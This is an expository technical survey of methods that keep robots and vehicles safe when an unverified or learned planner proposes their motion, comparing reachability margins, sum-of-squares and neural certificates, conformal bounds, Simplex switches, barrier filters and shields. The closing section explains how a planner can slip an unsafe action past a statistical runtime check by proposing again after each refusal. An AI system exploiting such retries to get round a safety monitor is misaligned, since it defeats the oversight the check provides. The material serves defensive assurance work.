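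Because $V$ multiplies both $K$ and the polynomials $L$, the full problem isn't convex. The software therefore alternates between improving $K$ with $V$ fixed and improving $V$ with $K$ fixed. It may fail to find a bound even when one exists. It may also stop at a $V$ that meets the conditions only to within a numerical tolerance, in which case a strict guarantee needs a further check.

Ten variables have 286 monomials of degree three or less, so $Q$ has 286 rows, whereas a grid would have $10^{16}$ points. But a closer fit to the true set needs a higher degree, and with monomials up to degree six, $Q$ has 8,008 rows.

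Singh and colleagues compared the method with HJ on the five-variable car. The HJ grid computation took about 25 hours and the sum-of-squares program took 5 minutes, but the HJ bound was about 0.2 metres tighter. The HJ bound is 42% smaller than the sum-of-squares bound according to the paper's text, but 42% of it according to a figure caption. Given the 0.2-metre difference, the sum-of-squares bound is somewhere between 0.35 and 0.5 metres. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the controller, because the optimal controller switches abruptly and a polynomial can only approximate the switch.

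For a four-variable model of a car following a point that moves at up to 0.1 metres per second, HJ gave a tracking-error bound of 0.1 metres in about 5 minutes, and sums of squares gave a bound of 0.3 metres in about 2 minutes. Saving three minutes is little reason to accept a margin three times as wide, and Singh and colleagues recommend HJ for models this small.

The largest example is an aircraft with eight coupled variables, too many to solve on a grid. The planning model flies at a constant 6.5 metres per second, turns with a radius of at least 30 metres and climbs or sinks at up to 0.65 metres per second. The program found a margin of ±5.6 metres along the direction of flight, ±3.8 metres sideways and ±4.5 metres vertically in under two hours. The aircraft is about 2 metres wide, so with the sideways margin on each side it needs a gap of about 9.6 metres. Part of the margin comes from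 the choice of planning model, whose speed equals the aircraft's normal speed in level flight. This leaves the aircraft little spare speed for catching up while it climbs or descends.

By contrast, the planner for a six-variable drone that moves in a vertical plane limited the point's acceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, which removed much of the margin, as an acceleration limit did on the line. The remaining margin, computed in less than three minutes, was ±0.36 metres horizontally and ±0.03 metres vertically.

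The models behind these numbers contain no wind, although a disturbance could enter the certificate in the same way as the planner's input. Sines and cosines also have to be replaced with polynomials. For the five-variable car, the program used polynomials of degree two and kept the heading error within 30 degrees, where they are close to the true functions. The proof strictly applies to this approximate model of the car.

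### Funnels and tubes

An older approach computes a safe region, called a *funnel*, around one path. A machine that starts inside the funnel stays inside it until the end of the manoeuvre. Since a robot in unknown surroundings can't know its path in advance, engineers can compute a library of funnels and let the robot chain them together in flight. The guarantee is as strong as that of a TEB, but the planner can choose only from the stored manoeuvres. If a neural network output an arbitrary path, the system would first have to replace it with the nearest sequence in the library.

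*Contraction* methods give a tube of fixed size around any path that the full model could fly. They use a controller that makes neighbouring trajectories approach each other at some rate $\lambda$. If a disturbance pushes the machine away at up to $\bar d$, the two effects balance at a distance of about $\bar d/\lambda$, up to a constant that depends on how the method measures distance. With $\lambda=2$ per second and a push of 0.2 metres per second, the tube is about 0.1 metres in radius. It can be this thin because the planner has to supply a path that already obeys the full dynamics. The drone in the earlier example couldn't fly the planned point's right-angled turn, so the tube offers no guarantee for it. Singh and colleagues note that quickly finding paths that obey the full dynamics is itself a serious computational problem, which the simple planning model was meant to avoid.

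### Networks trained on the equation

DeepReach keeps the HJ equation and drops the grid. A neural network takes a state and a time and outputs an estimate $V_\theta$ of the value, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Nobody has correct values for a large system to train it on, so Bansal and Tomlin train it on the equation itself. For the chase in the previous section, the loss at a sampled state and time is

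$$\big|V_\theta(r,0)-l(r)\big|+\lambda\,\left|\max\Big\{\frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t}+H,\;\;l(r)-V_\theta(r,t)\Big\}\right|.$$

The first term applies only at time zero. The second measures how much the network violates the variational inequality. If both were zero everywhere, $V_\theta$ would be the true value function. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

Training starts with time zero only and gradually extends the horizon, so that correct values spread backwards in time. The network uses sine units because the equation depends on gradients, and the more common ReLU units produce piecewise linear functions, whose gradients are piecewise constant. In tests with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid units, the squared error was about ten times as large as with sine units.

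Bansal and Tomlin first tried a chase between two vehicles, which has three variables in relative coordinates and a known, nearly exact solution. After 16 hours of training, the network misclassified states amounting to 0.43% of the volume. When they described the same chase with all six variables of the two vehicles, training took 17 hours and accuracy was almost the same. A chase with three vehicles and nine variables took 20 hours, and two cars passing a stranded vehicle, with ten variables, took 25. Training time depends more on the complexity of the value function than on the number of variables, although Bansal and Tomlin don't expect this to hold for every system.

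Engineers commonly analyse three vehicles as pairs and combine the unsafe states of each pair. The nine-variable problem modelled all three vehicles together, and the network found additional unsafe states. From these states, one pursuer can force the two others to collide with each other, although each could have escaped the pursuer in a two-vehicle chase.

None of this is a proof, because training tests the equation only at random samples, and the error can be larger between them. The invariance argument holds only if $V$ does not rise at any point of the boundary, so a small patch with the wrong gradient is enough to invalidate it, and a planner that happens to push there can carry the machine out of the set. An average error of a fraction of a percent does little to rule out such patches. Bansal and Tomlin could check the network against a known solution only for the two-vehicle chase,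 which can be solved on a grid in its three-variable form. Learned tracking bounds have the same weakness. Jeong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using DeepReach*, trained one network to give TEBs for a range of planner speeds, and their evidence that its bounds are wide enough is a comparison with grid results.

A learned unsafe set can be too small. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) addresses this by testing the network against its own controller. If the controller fails to keep the system safe from a state the network classifies as safe, the learned value at that state overstates its safety. The method searches for a single correction, the same for all states, that reclassifies every such state as unsafe. This correction is hard to compute exactly because the network is so nonlinear. The method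 therefore estimates it from random samples, which makes the guarantee probabilistic.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, obtain a worst-case guarantee. They prove that if the first loss term is below $\varepsilon_1$ and the second below $\varepsilon_2$ at every state and time, then the true value $V^*$ satisfies

$$|V_\theta(x,t)-V^*(x,t)|\;\le\;\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\,(T-t),$$

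where $T-t$ is the time remaining. A violation of size $\varepsilon_2$ acts like a small running charge that someone has left out of the game, and the charge adds up over time. Shifting the network's boundary by the total gives a set that certainly contains the true reachable set.

An SMT solver establishes the bounds "at every state". This kind of program either finds values that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities or proves that there are none. Here it searches for a state and time at which the loss is too large. If it finds one, training continues with extra samples nearby.

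Solanki and colleagues' worked example is a machine that controls its acceleration along a line, with two variables and a network of 16 units. The solver certified a total error bound of 0.30 in 23 minutes. It found a counterexample to a bound of 0.27 in 22 seconds, then certified that bound after retraining and a further 46 minutes. It certified 0.243 in 92 minutes, but retraining could not bring the loss below the next target of 0.219. The function that defines the starting set runs from $-0.5$ at the set's centre to 0 at its edge, so an error of 0.243 is nearly half that range. The horizon was one second, and the error bound grows with the horizon, so the method is hard to use for a TEB that must hold indefinitely. Solanki and colleagues say that the solver limits the size of the network in practice.

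### Learning the controller instead of the value

*A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that makes learning errors fall on the safe side. In many machines, each control enters the equations linearly and has a lower and an upper limit. The best command is always at one of these limits, so a small network can learn which one to use. The method works backwards in time. At each step, it tries both limits from many sampled states, simulates the rest of the chase with the networks it has already trained, and trains a new network on the better choices.

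The value of a state is the largest error in a simulated chase that starts there. A learned controller cannot outperform the optimal one, so against a perfect opponent its largest error is at least as large as the optimal controller's. The computed margin is therefore never too narrow, though it may be wider than necessary. This holds at every state, including those that training never sampled.

The argument fails if the opponent is also a learned network, because a learned opponent may not fully exploit the machine's weaknesses, and the margin may then be too small. In FaSTrack the planner is part of the opponent, so the margin is guaranteed for an arbitrary planner only if the opponent is perfect. A designer can work out the perfect opponent by hand for a machine that moves along a line, but nobody knows it for most large coupled models.

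For a four-variable vehicle without disturbances, a grid of 121 points per variable took three days, while the classifiers took 30 minutes. The networks needed about 10 kilobytes, compared with about 10 gigabytes for a dense four-variable grid. With two variables, the grid was faster, taking 20 seconds while the classifiers took 10 minutes. Rubies-Royo and colleagues also computed a tracking bound for a seven-variable drone whose equations are coupled because it can turn about its vertical axis. A small real drone then flew around obstacles and stayed well inside the bound. The flight supports the bound but doesn't prove it, because they had trained the controller against a learned opponent rather than a perfect one. In a six-variable model that a grid could check, the two kinds of opponent gave similar bounds.

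### A learned bound with a solver in the loop

Li and colleagues combine the simple boundary test of the sum-of-squares method with neural networks. They learn a controller $\kappa(e,v)$, a function $V(e)$ and an ellipsoid given by a matrix $E$ at the same time. The function $V$, which they call a storage function, must be zero at zero error, positive elsewhere and unbounded for large errors. Two further conditions must hold for every permitted planner input $v$ and disturbance $d$:

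$$V(e)\ge 1\;\Rightarrow\;\dot V(e,v,d)<0,\qquad\qquad V(e)\le 1\;\Rightarrow\;e^{\top}E\,e\le 1.$$

The first condition makes the set $V\le1$ invariant. The second puts the set inside the ellipsoid, which the planner uses as its margin. The method looks for the smallest ellipsoid for which both conditions hold.

The first condition is stricter than that of Singh and colleagues, because $V$ must also fall everywhere outside the set. This makes training easier, since random samples often land outside the set but almost never exactly on its boundary. It also brings the machine back to the set after a gust, as the method of Gong and colleagues does, though without their exponential rate.

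The method runs in a loop:

1. Training adjusts the controller, $V$ and $E$ to reduce the violations of the two conditions at sampled points and to shrink the ellipsoid. It also rewards the controller for imitating a slower expert that solves an optimisation problem for each command.
2. An SMT solver searches for an error, a planner input and a disturbance that violate one of the conditions.
3. If it finds such a counterexample, the software adds it to the training data and returns to step 1.
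4. If there is none, the software returns the controller and the ellipsoid.

The loop also ends after a fixed number of rounds and returns the latest networks, even if the solver has not accepted them. A user who wants a guarantee has to check whether the solver accepted the returned networks.

Li and colleagues state that the certificate holds only within a chosen search domain and up to the solver's numerical precision. The precision limit may be less serious. Solanki and colleagues explain that their solver works on a slightly loosened version of the problem. Some of the counterexamples it reports may be false, but if it finds none for the loosened version, there are none for the exact one either. Low precision then adds training rounds without weakening the proof.

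The search domain matters more, because the solver misses any violation outside it. Li and colleagues build $V$ as a squared network output plus $\delta_V\,e^{\top}e$, where $\delta_V$ is a small positive constant chosen by the designer. The set $V\le1$ therefore lies inside a ball of radius $1/\sqrt{\delta_V}$ around zero error. If the search domain contains this ball, the solver has checked the set's whole boundary, which is enough to establish invariance. The guaranteed return after a gust still holds only from errors inside the domain.

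They tested the method on three simulated vehicles. A four-variable car model followed a point, and a six-variable model of a 1,670-kilogram car with tyre forces followed a simpler car model without tyre forces. The third vehicle was FaSTrack's ten-variable drone model. The tracking errors stayed within the bounds, and the drone passed between enlarged obstacles without a collision.

Li and colleagues do not compare the width of the learned margins in these runs with that of margins from other methods. The drone would have suited such a comparison because its equations split into small parts. The six-variable car is a harder test of scale because its equations are coupled. For that car, the researchers measured how often fresh random samples violated the conditions. The solver loop reduced this rate substantially, but a certificate requires that no violation exist at all.

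### Margins from recorded errors

If no model is good enough for a proof, engineers can still fly the machine many times and measure how far it strays. *Conformal prediction* turns such recordings into a margin with a stated probability. The recipe for a failure rate of at most $\delta$ is short:

1. Record $n$ runs and note the largest tracking error $s_i$ of each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
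3. Take the one with rank $k=\lceil(1-\delta)(n+1)\rceil$ as the margin $q$.

The next run then stays within $q$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 99 runs and $\delta=0.05$, the rank $k$ is 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. The method assumes only that the new run is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ runs is equally likely. It needs no model of the machine or the wind. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$, so it takes one of the first $k$ with probability at least $k/(n+1)$.

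Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, applied the recipe to a simulated car with a learned controller. Each run's score was the total distance by which it left a series of safe boxes along the path and missed the goal, so a score of zero meant a fully successful run. They simulated 1,000 runs with random starting points and disturbances, and all scored zero. With $\delta=0.001$ the rank is $\lceil 0.999\times1001\rceil=1000$, so the bound is the largest of the 1,000 scores, which is zero. A future run therefore succeeds with probability at least 99.9%.

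That figure is an average over everything random, including the 1,000 recorded runs, so it does not establish that this particular controller fails less than once in a thousand runs. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would still complete 1,000 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. The number of recorded runs also limits how low a failure rate can be claimed. Claiming a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 recorded runs.

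Exchangeability is the larger problem for unverified planners, because the guarantee holds only for the conditions under which the runs were recorded, including the path. Xu and colleagues drew the starting points and disturbances independently, around a fixed path. For each of three starting positions, they computed a new path, trained a new controller and simulated another 1,000 runs. They also recorded 1,000 new runs each time they enlarged the region of starting points, by 10%, 20% and 30%.

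A new planner changes those conditions. Suppose the machine on a line has $a=2$ m/s² and a top planning speed of 1 m/s, and the old planner always braked gently. The machine followed the plan almost perfectly, and the recorded errors gave a margin of 5 centimetres at 99.9% coverage. The new planner sometimes reverses at full speed, which makes the machine overshoot by $2v^2/a=1$ metre. If this happens once in every run, the margin's true coverage is zero, even though the wind, the machine and the controller haven't changed.

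After any such change, the coverage is at least $1-\delta-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the old and new error distributions, that is, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. To use this bound, engineers must estimate $\Delta$ before they trust the new planner, and they can do so only by running it or by restricting what it may do.

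Even an unchanged planner can cause the problem. If engineers record errors without a margin and then enlarge the obstacles by $q$, the planner plans different paths, perhaps with sharper turns, so they have to record the errors again with the margin in place. A planner that keeps learning in service would need new recordings after every update.

The methods compare as follows. The sizes are those of the largest examples mentioned so far, in state variables.

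| Method | Kind of guarantee | Size of system | Independent of the planner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HJ on a grid | Worst case, up to grid error | 5 if coupled, 10 if the equations split | Yes, within the permitted inputs |
| Sums of squares | Worst case for a polynomial model, with a wider margin | 8 | Yes, within the permitted inputs |
| Library of funnels | Worst case around each stored manoeuvre | No example given | No, the planner must choose from the library |
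| Contraction tube | Worst case around a path | No example given | Only if the path obeys the full model |
| DeepReach | None alone, probabilistic after a sampled correction | 10 before correction | Intended, but not proven |
| Network with certified loss | Worst case for a limited time | 2 | Yes, if the planner's input counts as a disturbance |
| Classifiers | Worst case if the perfect opponent is known, otherwise none | 7, without the guarantee | Only with the perfect opponent |
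| Learned bound with solver | Worst case in the search domain, once the solver finds no counterexample | 10 | Yes, within the permitted inputs |
| Conformal prediction | Probability for runs like the recorded ones | 3, with no limit in principle | No |

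## Checking each proposal instead: reachable sets, switches and filters

A TEB must cover the worst plan that the planning model permits, even if the planner never proposes it. Software can instead check each proposal as it arrives. This check can use the machine's current speed and the actual command, so it is usually less restrictive, but it must finish before the proposal takes effect.

### Manoeuvres with a precomputed footprint

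Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design*, present reachability-based trajectory design (RTD), a method for ground robots among static obstacles. They argue that a library of fixed manoeuvres covers too few paths, and that FaSTrack has to bound the error for "too many". In RTD, the planner chooses from a continuous family of short manoeuvres. For a two-wheeled Segway robot, each manoeuvre is an arc whose parameter $k$ consists of a turn rate and a speed, both constant for the whole plan.

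Before the drive, the software works out what ground the robot can sweep during each manoeuvre. It adds the tracking error to the planning model as a disturbance:

$$\dot p=f(t,p,k)+g(t,p,k)\,d(t),\qquad |d(t)|\le 1.$$

Here $f$ is the planning model, $g$ limits how fast the error can grow in each coordinate, and $d$ can be any error within that limit. The swept set $S(k)$ contains every position that any part of the robot can occupy within $T$ seconds. A sum-of-squares program finds a polynomial $w(p,k)$ that is at least 1 whenever $p$ lies in $S(k)$.

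During the drive, each obstacle point $p$ rules out all parameters with $w(p,k)\ge 1$, and an optimiser picks the best of the rest. An obstacle's edge has infinitely many points, so the software enlarges the obstacle slightly and checks a finite set of points on the new edge. The Segway is round and 76 centimetres wide, so it can push only about 5 centimetres into a 37-centimetre gap between points. With 5 centimetres of padding, one point every 37 centimetres along a straight edge is enough. In simulation, the researchers padded obstacles by only a millimetre, which required a point every 5.5 centimetres and gave the optimiser more inequalities to satisfy.

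The robot always has a way to stop. While it drives one manoeuvre, the software searches for the next. If the search fails or runs out of time, the robot brakes inside the swept set of the current manoeuvre, which the earlier check has shown to be clear. The horizon must be long enough to leave room for this braking. The real Segway replanned every half-second and took about 1.5 seconds and at most 0.625 metres to stop from 1.25 m/s. A two-second horizon would cover both times but require 2.5 metres of clear path at full speed. Kousik and colleagues instead chose one second, which gives a 1.25-metre path and leaves 0.625 metres for braking after the half-second of planning.

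The sensors must also see far enough for the next plan. With a planning time $\tau$, a top speed $v_{\max}$ and a position error of at most $\varepsilon$, the required range is

$$D\ge (T+\tau)\,v_{\max}+2\varepsilon,$$

or about 2.2 metres for the Segway, whose sensor could see 4 metres. A later version, *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints* (2023), builds the stop into the family, so every manoeuvre ends at zero velocity.

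RTD needs less room than a TEB for an arbitrary planner because the robot only has to follow smooth manoeuvres. In the example on the line, limiting the point's acceleration removed the margin for the same reason. A neural network could replace the optimiser in choosing $k$, because the safety argument depends only on $k$ passing the check. As with a library of funnels, the software would have to replace any free-form path with the nearest permitted manoeuvre.

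The theorem assumes that $g$ bounds the tracking error. Kousik and colleagues fitted $g$ to simulated errors from sampled starting states and verified the braking of a second, car-like robot by experiment. The guarantee for the real robots therefore depends on these samples and experiments. Both robots stayed safe in thousands of simulations and dozens of hardware runs.

The offline computation needs a lot of memory. For the car-like robot, whose model has seven variables, a polynomial of degree six took 504 gigabytes, and degree eight needed more than the 3.5 terabytes the computer had. The researchers reached degree eight by splitting the model into two parts, each of which took 473 gigabytes.

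### A switch that acts while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, does not restrict the form of the plan. An unverified controller runs the machine, with a verified controller as a fallback, and a switch selects between them at each check. The safety controller that caught the falling drone in the tests by Fisac and colleagues worked in much the same way.

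The switch needs a *recoverable set* $\mathcal R$. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this as an invariant set of the fallback controller with no states that break a safety rule. Suppose the switch checks every $T$ seconds. At state $x$, it accepts a command $u$ only if

$$\mathrm{Reach}_{[0,T]}(x,u)\subseteq\mathcal R,$$

where the left side contains every state that can occur before the next check, under any permitted disturbance. A machine that starts in $\mathcal R$ then stays there. If the switch accepts the command, the machine is still in $\mathcal R$ at the next check, and if the switch refuses, the fallback keeps it there. The argument doesn't depend on how the unverified controller chose $u$.

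The car from the first section needs $v^2/(2b)=75$ metres to stop from $v=30$ m/s with a braking deceleration of $b=6$ m/s². If it holds its speed until the next check, it covers another $vT$ metres first, so its distance $d$ from the wall must satisfy

$$d\ge vT+\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The unverified controller may also speed up in the meantime. With a constant acceleration $u$, the car covers $vT+uT^2/2$ metres and then has to brake from $v+uT$. The condition becomes

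$$d\;\ge\; vT+\frac{uT^2}{2}+\frac{(v+uT)^2}{2b}\;=\;\frac{v^2}{2b}+\Big(1+\frac ub\Big)\Big(vT+\frac{uT^2}{2}\Big).$$

The last product is the extra distance needed to wait until the next check. It is zero if the car is already braking as hard as it can ($u=-b$), and it grows with the acceleration. The table gives the required distance in metres.

| Time between checks | Brake at 3 m/s² | Hold speed | Accelerate at 3 m/s² |
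|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 76.5 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| 0.5 s | 82.3 | 90.0 | 98.1 |
| 1 s | 89.3 | 105.0 | 122.3 |

A switch that reads the proposed command can use the column that applies, but one that reads only the state must always assume the greatest possible acceleration. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common form of this worst-case assumption, in which the designer shrinks the recoverable set by the largest change in state possible in one time step.

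In practice, $T$ must also cover the delays in sensing, computing and braking. The assumed deceleration matters even more. If the designer can count on only 3 m/s² because the road may be wet, the stopping distance doubles to 150 metres, and the switch enforces that distance on dry days too.

A popular rule is to simulate the unverified controller for a few seconds and switch to the fallback if the simulation ends in a collision. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this doesn't guarantee safety, because the fallback may take over too late to prevent a collision. With a two-second look-ahead, the car at 30 m/s would start to brake 60 metres from the wall and hit it at about 13 m/s. Switching at the edge of the recoverable set avoids this, but Miller and colleagues show that it can rule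 out safe uses of the unverified controller. For example, if the fallback can only brake, the switch will stop a controller that was about to steer around the wall.

The guarantee also requires the switch and the fallback to run correctly in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes. If they share an operating system with the unverified controller and that system crashes, the guarantee no longer holds.

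Several fallback controllers can together recover from more states than one can. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, gave a delivery robot two fallbacks for following a path and required it to stay within one metre of that path. Before the drive, their software divided the possible path curvatures into narrow ranges and computed the states from which each fallback could recover in each range. During the drive, the switch estimated how sharply the upcoming path bent and used only the matching ranges. It accepted a command if at least one fallback could recover afterwards. This allows more commands than a single recoverable set for all curvatures would, but the estimate must stay correct for as long as the recovery may take.

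Because most of the computation happens beforehand, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. In a simulation with the same equations as the proof, looking one step ahead was enough to keep the robot safe. Jäger and colleagues used a more realistic simulator, which includes dynamics that the proof leaves out, to find how much further ahead the switch had to look. Tests on the real robot, with a controller trained by imitation, indicated that this horizon was about right. The proof covers only the simple model, so the evidence that the real robot stays safe is experimental.

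### Changing a command as little as possible

A switch replaces the whole command even if a small correction would do. A *control barrier function* lets a filter make the small correction. It is a function $h(x)$ that measures the remaining safety reserve and is zero at the edge of the safe set. For a machine with dynamics $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, the filter permits only commands that satisfy

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha\big(h(x)\big)\ge 0.$$

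The first term is the rate at which the reserve changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases from there, so the reserve may shrink quickly while it is large but may not shrink at all once it is used up. From the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to the proposal $u_{\text{des}}$:

$$u_{\text{act}}=\arg\min_{u\in U}\|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to the inequality above.}$$

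This is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve quickly because the inequality is linear in $u$. A proposal that satisfies the inequality passes unchanged.

For the car, the reserve is the distance left over after a full stop, $h=d-v^2/(2b)$. With $\alpha(h)=\alpha h$ for a constant $\alpha$, the inequality becomes a limit on acceleration:

$$u\le -b+\frac{\alpha\, b\,h}{v}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ per second, the car may hold 30 m/s until its reserve is down to 60 metres, 135 metres from the wall. If it were still at 30 m/s at 105 metres, it would have to brake at 3 m/s² or more. With $\alpha=2$, the filter first acts at 90 metres. The Simplex switch with checks every 0.1 seconds does not act until 78 metres, but then brakes at full force. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, simulated a similar approach with ten checks a second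 and likewise found the barrier filters slightly more conservative than the switches, because of $\alpha$.

Researchers disagree about how smoothly such filters act. Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier filters avoid the abrupt back-and-forth of a switch, while Jäger and colleagues warn that small fluctuations near the edge can turn the constraint on and off and make the command chatter. In the car example, the choice of $\alpha$ partly explains the difference. A larger $\alpha$ makes the filter act later, but also more like a switch. At 30 m/s, an error of one metre in the measured distance changes the permitted acceleration by 0.1 m/s² if $\alpha=0.5$, but by 4 m/s² if $\alpha=20$.

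Finding $h$ is harder than using it. The distance to the wall does not work on its own, because its rate of change is $-v$, which the present command cannot alter. The function must also leave at least one permitted command in every safe state. The car's $h$ does this because full braking keeps the reserve constant, but a function that assumes braking of 8 m/s² would not do so for a car that can brake at only 6 m/s². For complicated machines, designers can obtain $h$ from HJ reachability or sums of squares, with the drawbacks described earlier. Jäger and colleagues add that several constraints can conflict and leave no solution, and that the program becomes hard to solve within a fixed time if the command doesn't enter the equations linearly.

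The inequality also has to hold between two computations. For linear systems, the reserve $\delta$ that Ogri and colleagues calculate covers this gap.

### Carrying a backup plan

A predictive filter avoids the search for a large safe set. It needs only a small *backup set* $\mathcal B$ in which the machine can stay safely, such as all positions where a car stands still away from obstacles. For each proposal, it looks for a plan that starts with a command close to the proposed one and ends in the backup set:

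$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_0-u_{\text{des}}\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=F(x_i,u_i),\quad u_i\in U,\quad x_i\in\mathcal A,\quad x_N\in\mathcal B.$$

Here $x_0$ is the present state, $F$ predicts the next state and $\mathcal A$ is the set of states that break no rule. The machine carries out $u_0$ and keeps the remaining inputs as a backup plan, which still leads safely to $\mathcal B$ from the next state. If the filter finds nothing better in time at the next step, the machine follows the backup plan.

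Hobbs and colleagues describe a simpler version that simulates one fixed recovery manoeuvre after the proposed command and accepts the command if the manoeuvre ends in the backup set. They also explain that the software that proposes recovery plans needs no verification, because a monitor checks each plan before the machine relies on it. If no new plan passes, the machine follows the last one that did. Even a neural network can therefore propose the recovery, provided that the monitor, the model and the controller that carries out the plan are sound.

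Machines that can't stop need another kind of backup set. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can coast on an orbit that stays clear of another spacecraft. In one simulation presented by Hobbs and colleagues, a spacecraft had to stay at least half a kilometre from another and below a speed limit that fell as it got closer. The filter accepted a command only if an optimiser could still find a safe route from the next state to one of these coasting orbits.

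The prediction horizon limits what the filter can permit. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs five seconds to stop from 30 m/s. With a three-second horizon, the filter can't find a plan that stops the car from above 18 m/s, so it holds the car to that speed even on an empty road. A longer horizon removes this limit but takes more computation and gives prediction errors more time to grow. A larger backup set shortens the plans, but the designer has to compute it beforehand. Software usually checks the predicted path at separate points in time, so a strict proof needs an extra allowance for what happens between those points.

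### Shields for discrete systems

For a system with finitely many states and actions, a program can work out exactly which actions are safe. Computer scientists call the resulting filter a *shield*. The calculation treats the system as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment then picks one of its possible outcomes:

1. Start with all states that break no rule.
2. Remove every state in which each action has at least one possible outcome outside the remaining set.
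3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

The states that remain form an invariant set. The shield allows an action if all its possible outcomes are in this set and blocks it otherwise. This makes the shield *maximally permissive*, because it blocks an action only when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. Miller and colleagues therefore class shields as both safe and optimal, and barrier filters as safe but not optimal. They also note that solving the game requires a model and can take a lot of computation.

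Ordinary shields check one state at a time, so the designer has to do extra work to enforce a rule about speed or acceleration. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) handle such rules directly by computing speed from two consecutive positions, acceleration from three, and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) from four.

Suppose a car on a road of numbered cells moves four cells per step and may change its speed by at most one cell per step. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it moves another $3+2+1=6$ cells before stopping. With only five free cells in front of it, it hasn't broken any rule yet, but it can no longer avoid breaking one. The shield must therefore intervene earlier, and it can't determine when from the car's current position alone.

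A rule of order $k$ depends on $k+1$ consecutive positions, so the obvious method treats every sequence of $k+1$ positions as one state of a larger game. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield needs to store only the last $k$ positions, because the outcome of the proposed action supplies the final one, and that fewer are not enough in general. For a jerk rule on a road with 100 cells, this reduces the number of full-length histories from 100 million to one million. If speed, acceleration and jerk are all limited, their software solves the speed game first and discards the losing histories, then does the same for acceleration before it considers jerk. In their experiments, both improvements substantially reduced the computation needed to produce the shield.

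A shield's optimality applies to the discrete model. For a real car, the designer must treat every position within a cell as possible, so a shield built on coarse cells blocks some actions that are safe on the road. With finer cells it blocks fewer of them, but the game to solve is larger, much as a finer grid enlarges the computation in HJ reachability.

### How the checks compare with a tracking margin

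The designs differ most in when they do the work and in what happens if a check is late.

| Design | Needed from the planner | Work beforehand | Work in motion | If the check is slow | Where conservatism enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEB | Inputs within fixed limits | Margin and tracking controller | Check the path, look up the tracking command | The sensors must see further | Worst plan within the limits |
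| RTD | A manoeuvre from the family | Swept set of every manoeuvre | Test the parameter against obstacles | The robot brakes on its current plan | Bounds on the swept sets, limited family |
| Simplex | Nothing, or the next command | Fallback and recoverable set | Test the state after the command | The switch must act earlier | What the fallback can recover from |
| Barrier filter | Next command | Barrier function | Solve a quadratic program | The filter needs a larger reserve | Shape of $h$, choice of $\alpha$ |
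| Predictive filter | Next command | Backup set | Find or simulate a backup plan | The machine follows its last plan | Horizon and backup set |
| Shield | Next action | Solve the game | Look up the permitted actions | The model needs longer time steps | Size of the cells, worst-case outcomes |

RTD and predictive filters tolerate late answers best, because the machine already has a complete plan that ends safely. It can stay safe without a new decision, though it may stop more often than necessary. The other checks need a new result in every control cycle, or a way to handle a missing one. FaSTrack also tolerates a late planner, but its tracking controller must run on time.

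The checks have an advantage when the machine moves slowly. Suppose the car can both accelerate and brake at 6 m/s², and a FaSTrack planner may move its point forwards at any speed from 0 to 30 m/s. In a frame moving at 15 m/s, the point can move at up to 15 m/s in either direction, so the formula for the line gives a margin of $15^2/6=37.5$ metres on each side. In a yard 60 metres long with a wall at each end, the margins overlap and leave no room for the point. A Simplex switch lets the car into this yard at any speed from which it can still stop. FaSTrack would need a slower planning model there, such as one limited to 10 m/s, whose margin is about 4.2 metres.

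## Theorems on when safety does not depend on the planner

A Simplex switch or barrier filter with exact state information treats the same command the same way every time, so proposing it again does not change the outcome. Checks on learned planners, however, are often statistical. They may simulate a proposal under random disturbances or score it with a trained network, and they occasionally pass an unsafe action. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie et al., 2026) shows that a planner can get past such a check without being adversarial, just by proposing something else after each refusal.

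### Retries

Suppose the test passes any given bad action with probability $\alpha$. If the planner makes $k$ bad proposals and the test errs independently on each, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^k.$$

At $\alpha=0.05$, this is 0.40 for 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50. This is how planners work when they sample many candidates and carry out the first one that passes.

The chance of at least one error in $k$ tests depends on how the errors are related. If all the tests rely on the same wrong estimate of the state, they may err together, and the chance stays at $\alpha = 0.05$. If no two tests ever err together, the chance is $k\alpha$, which reaches 0.5 after 10 proposals and 1 after 20.

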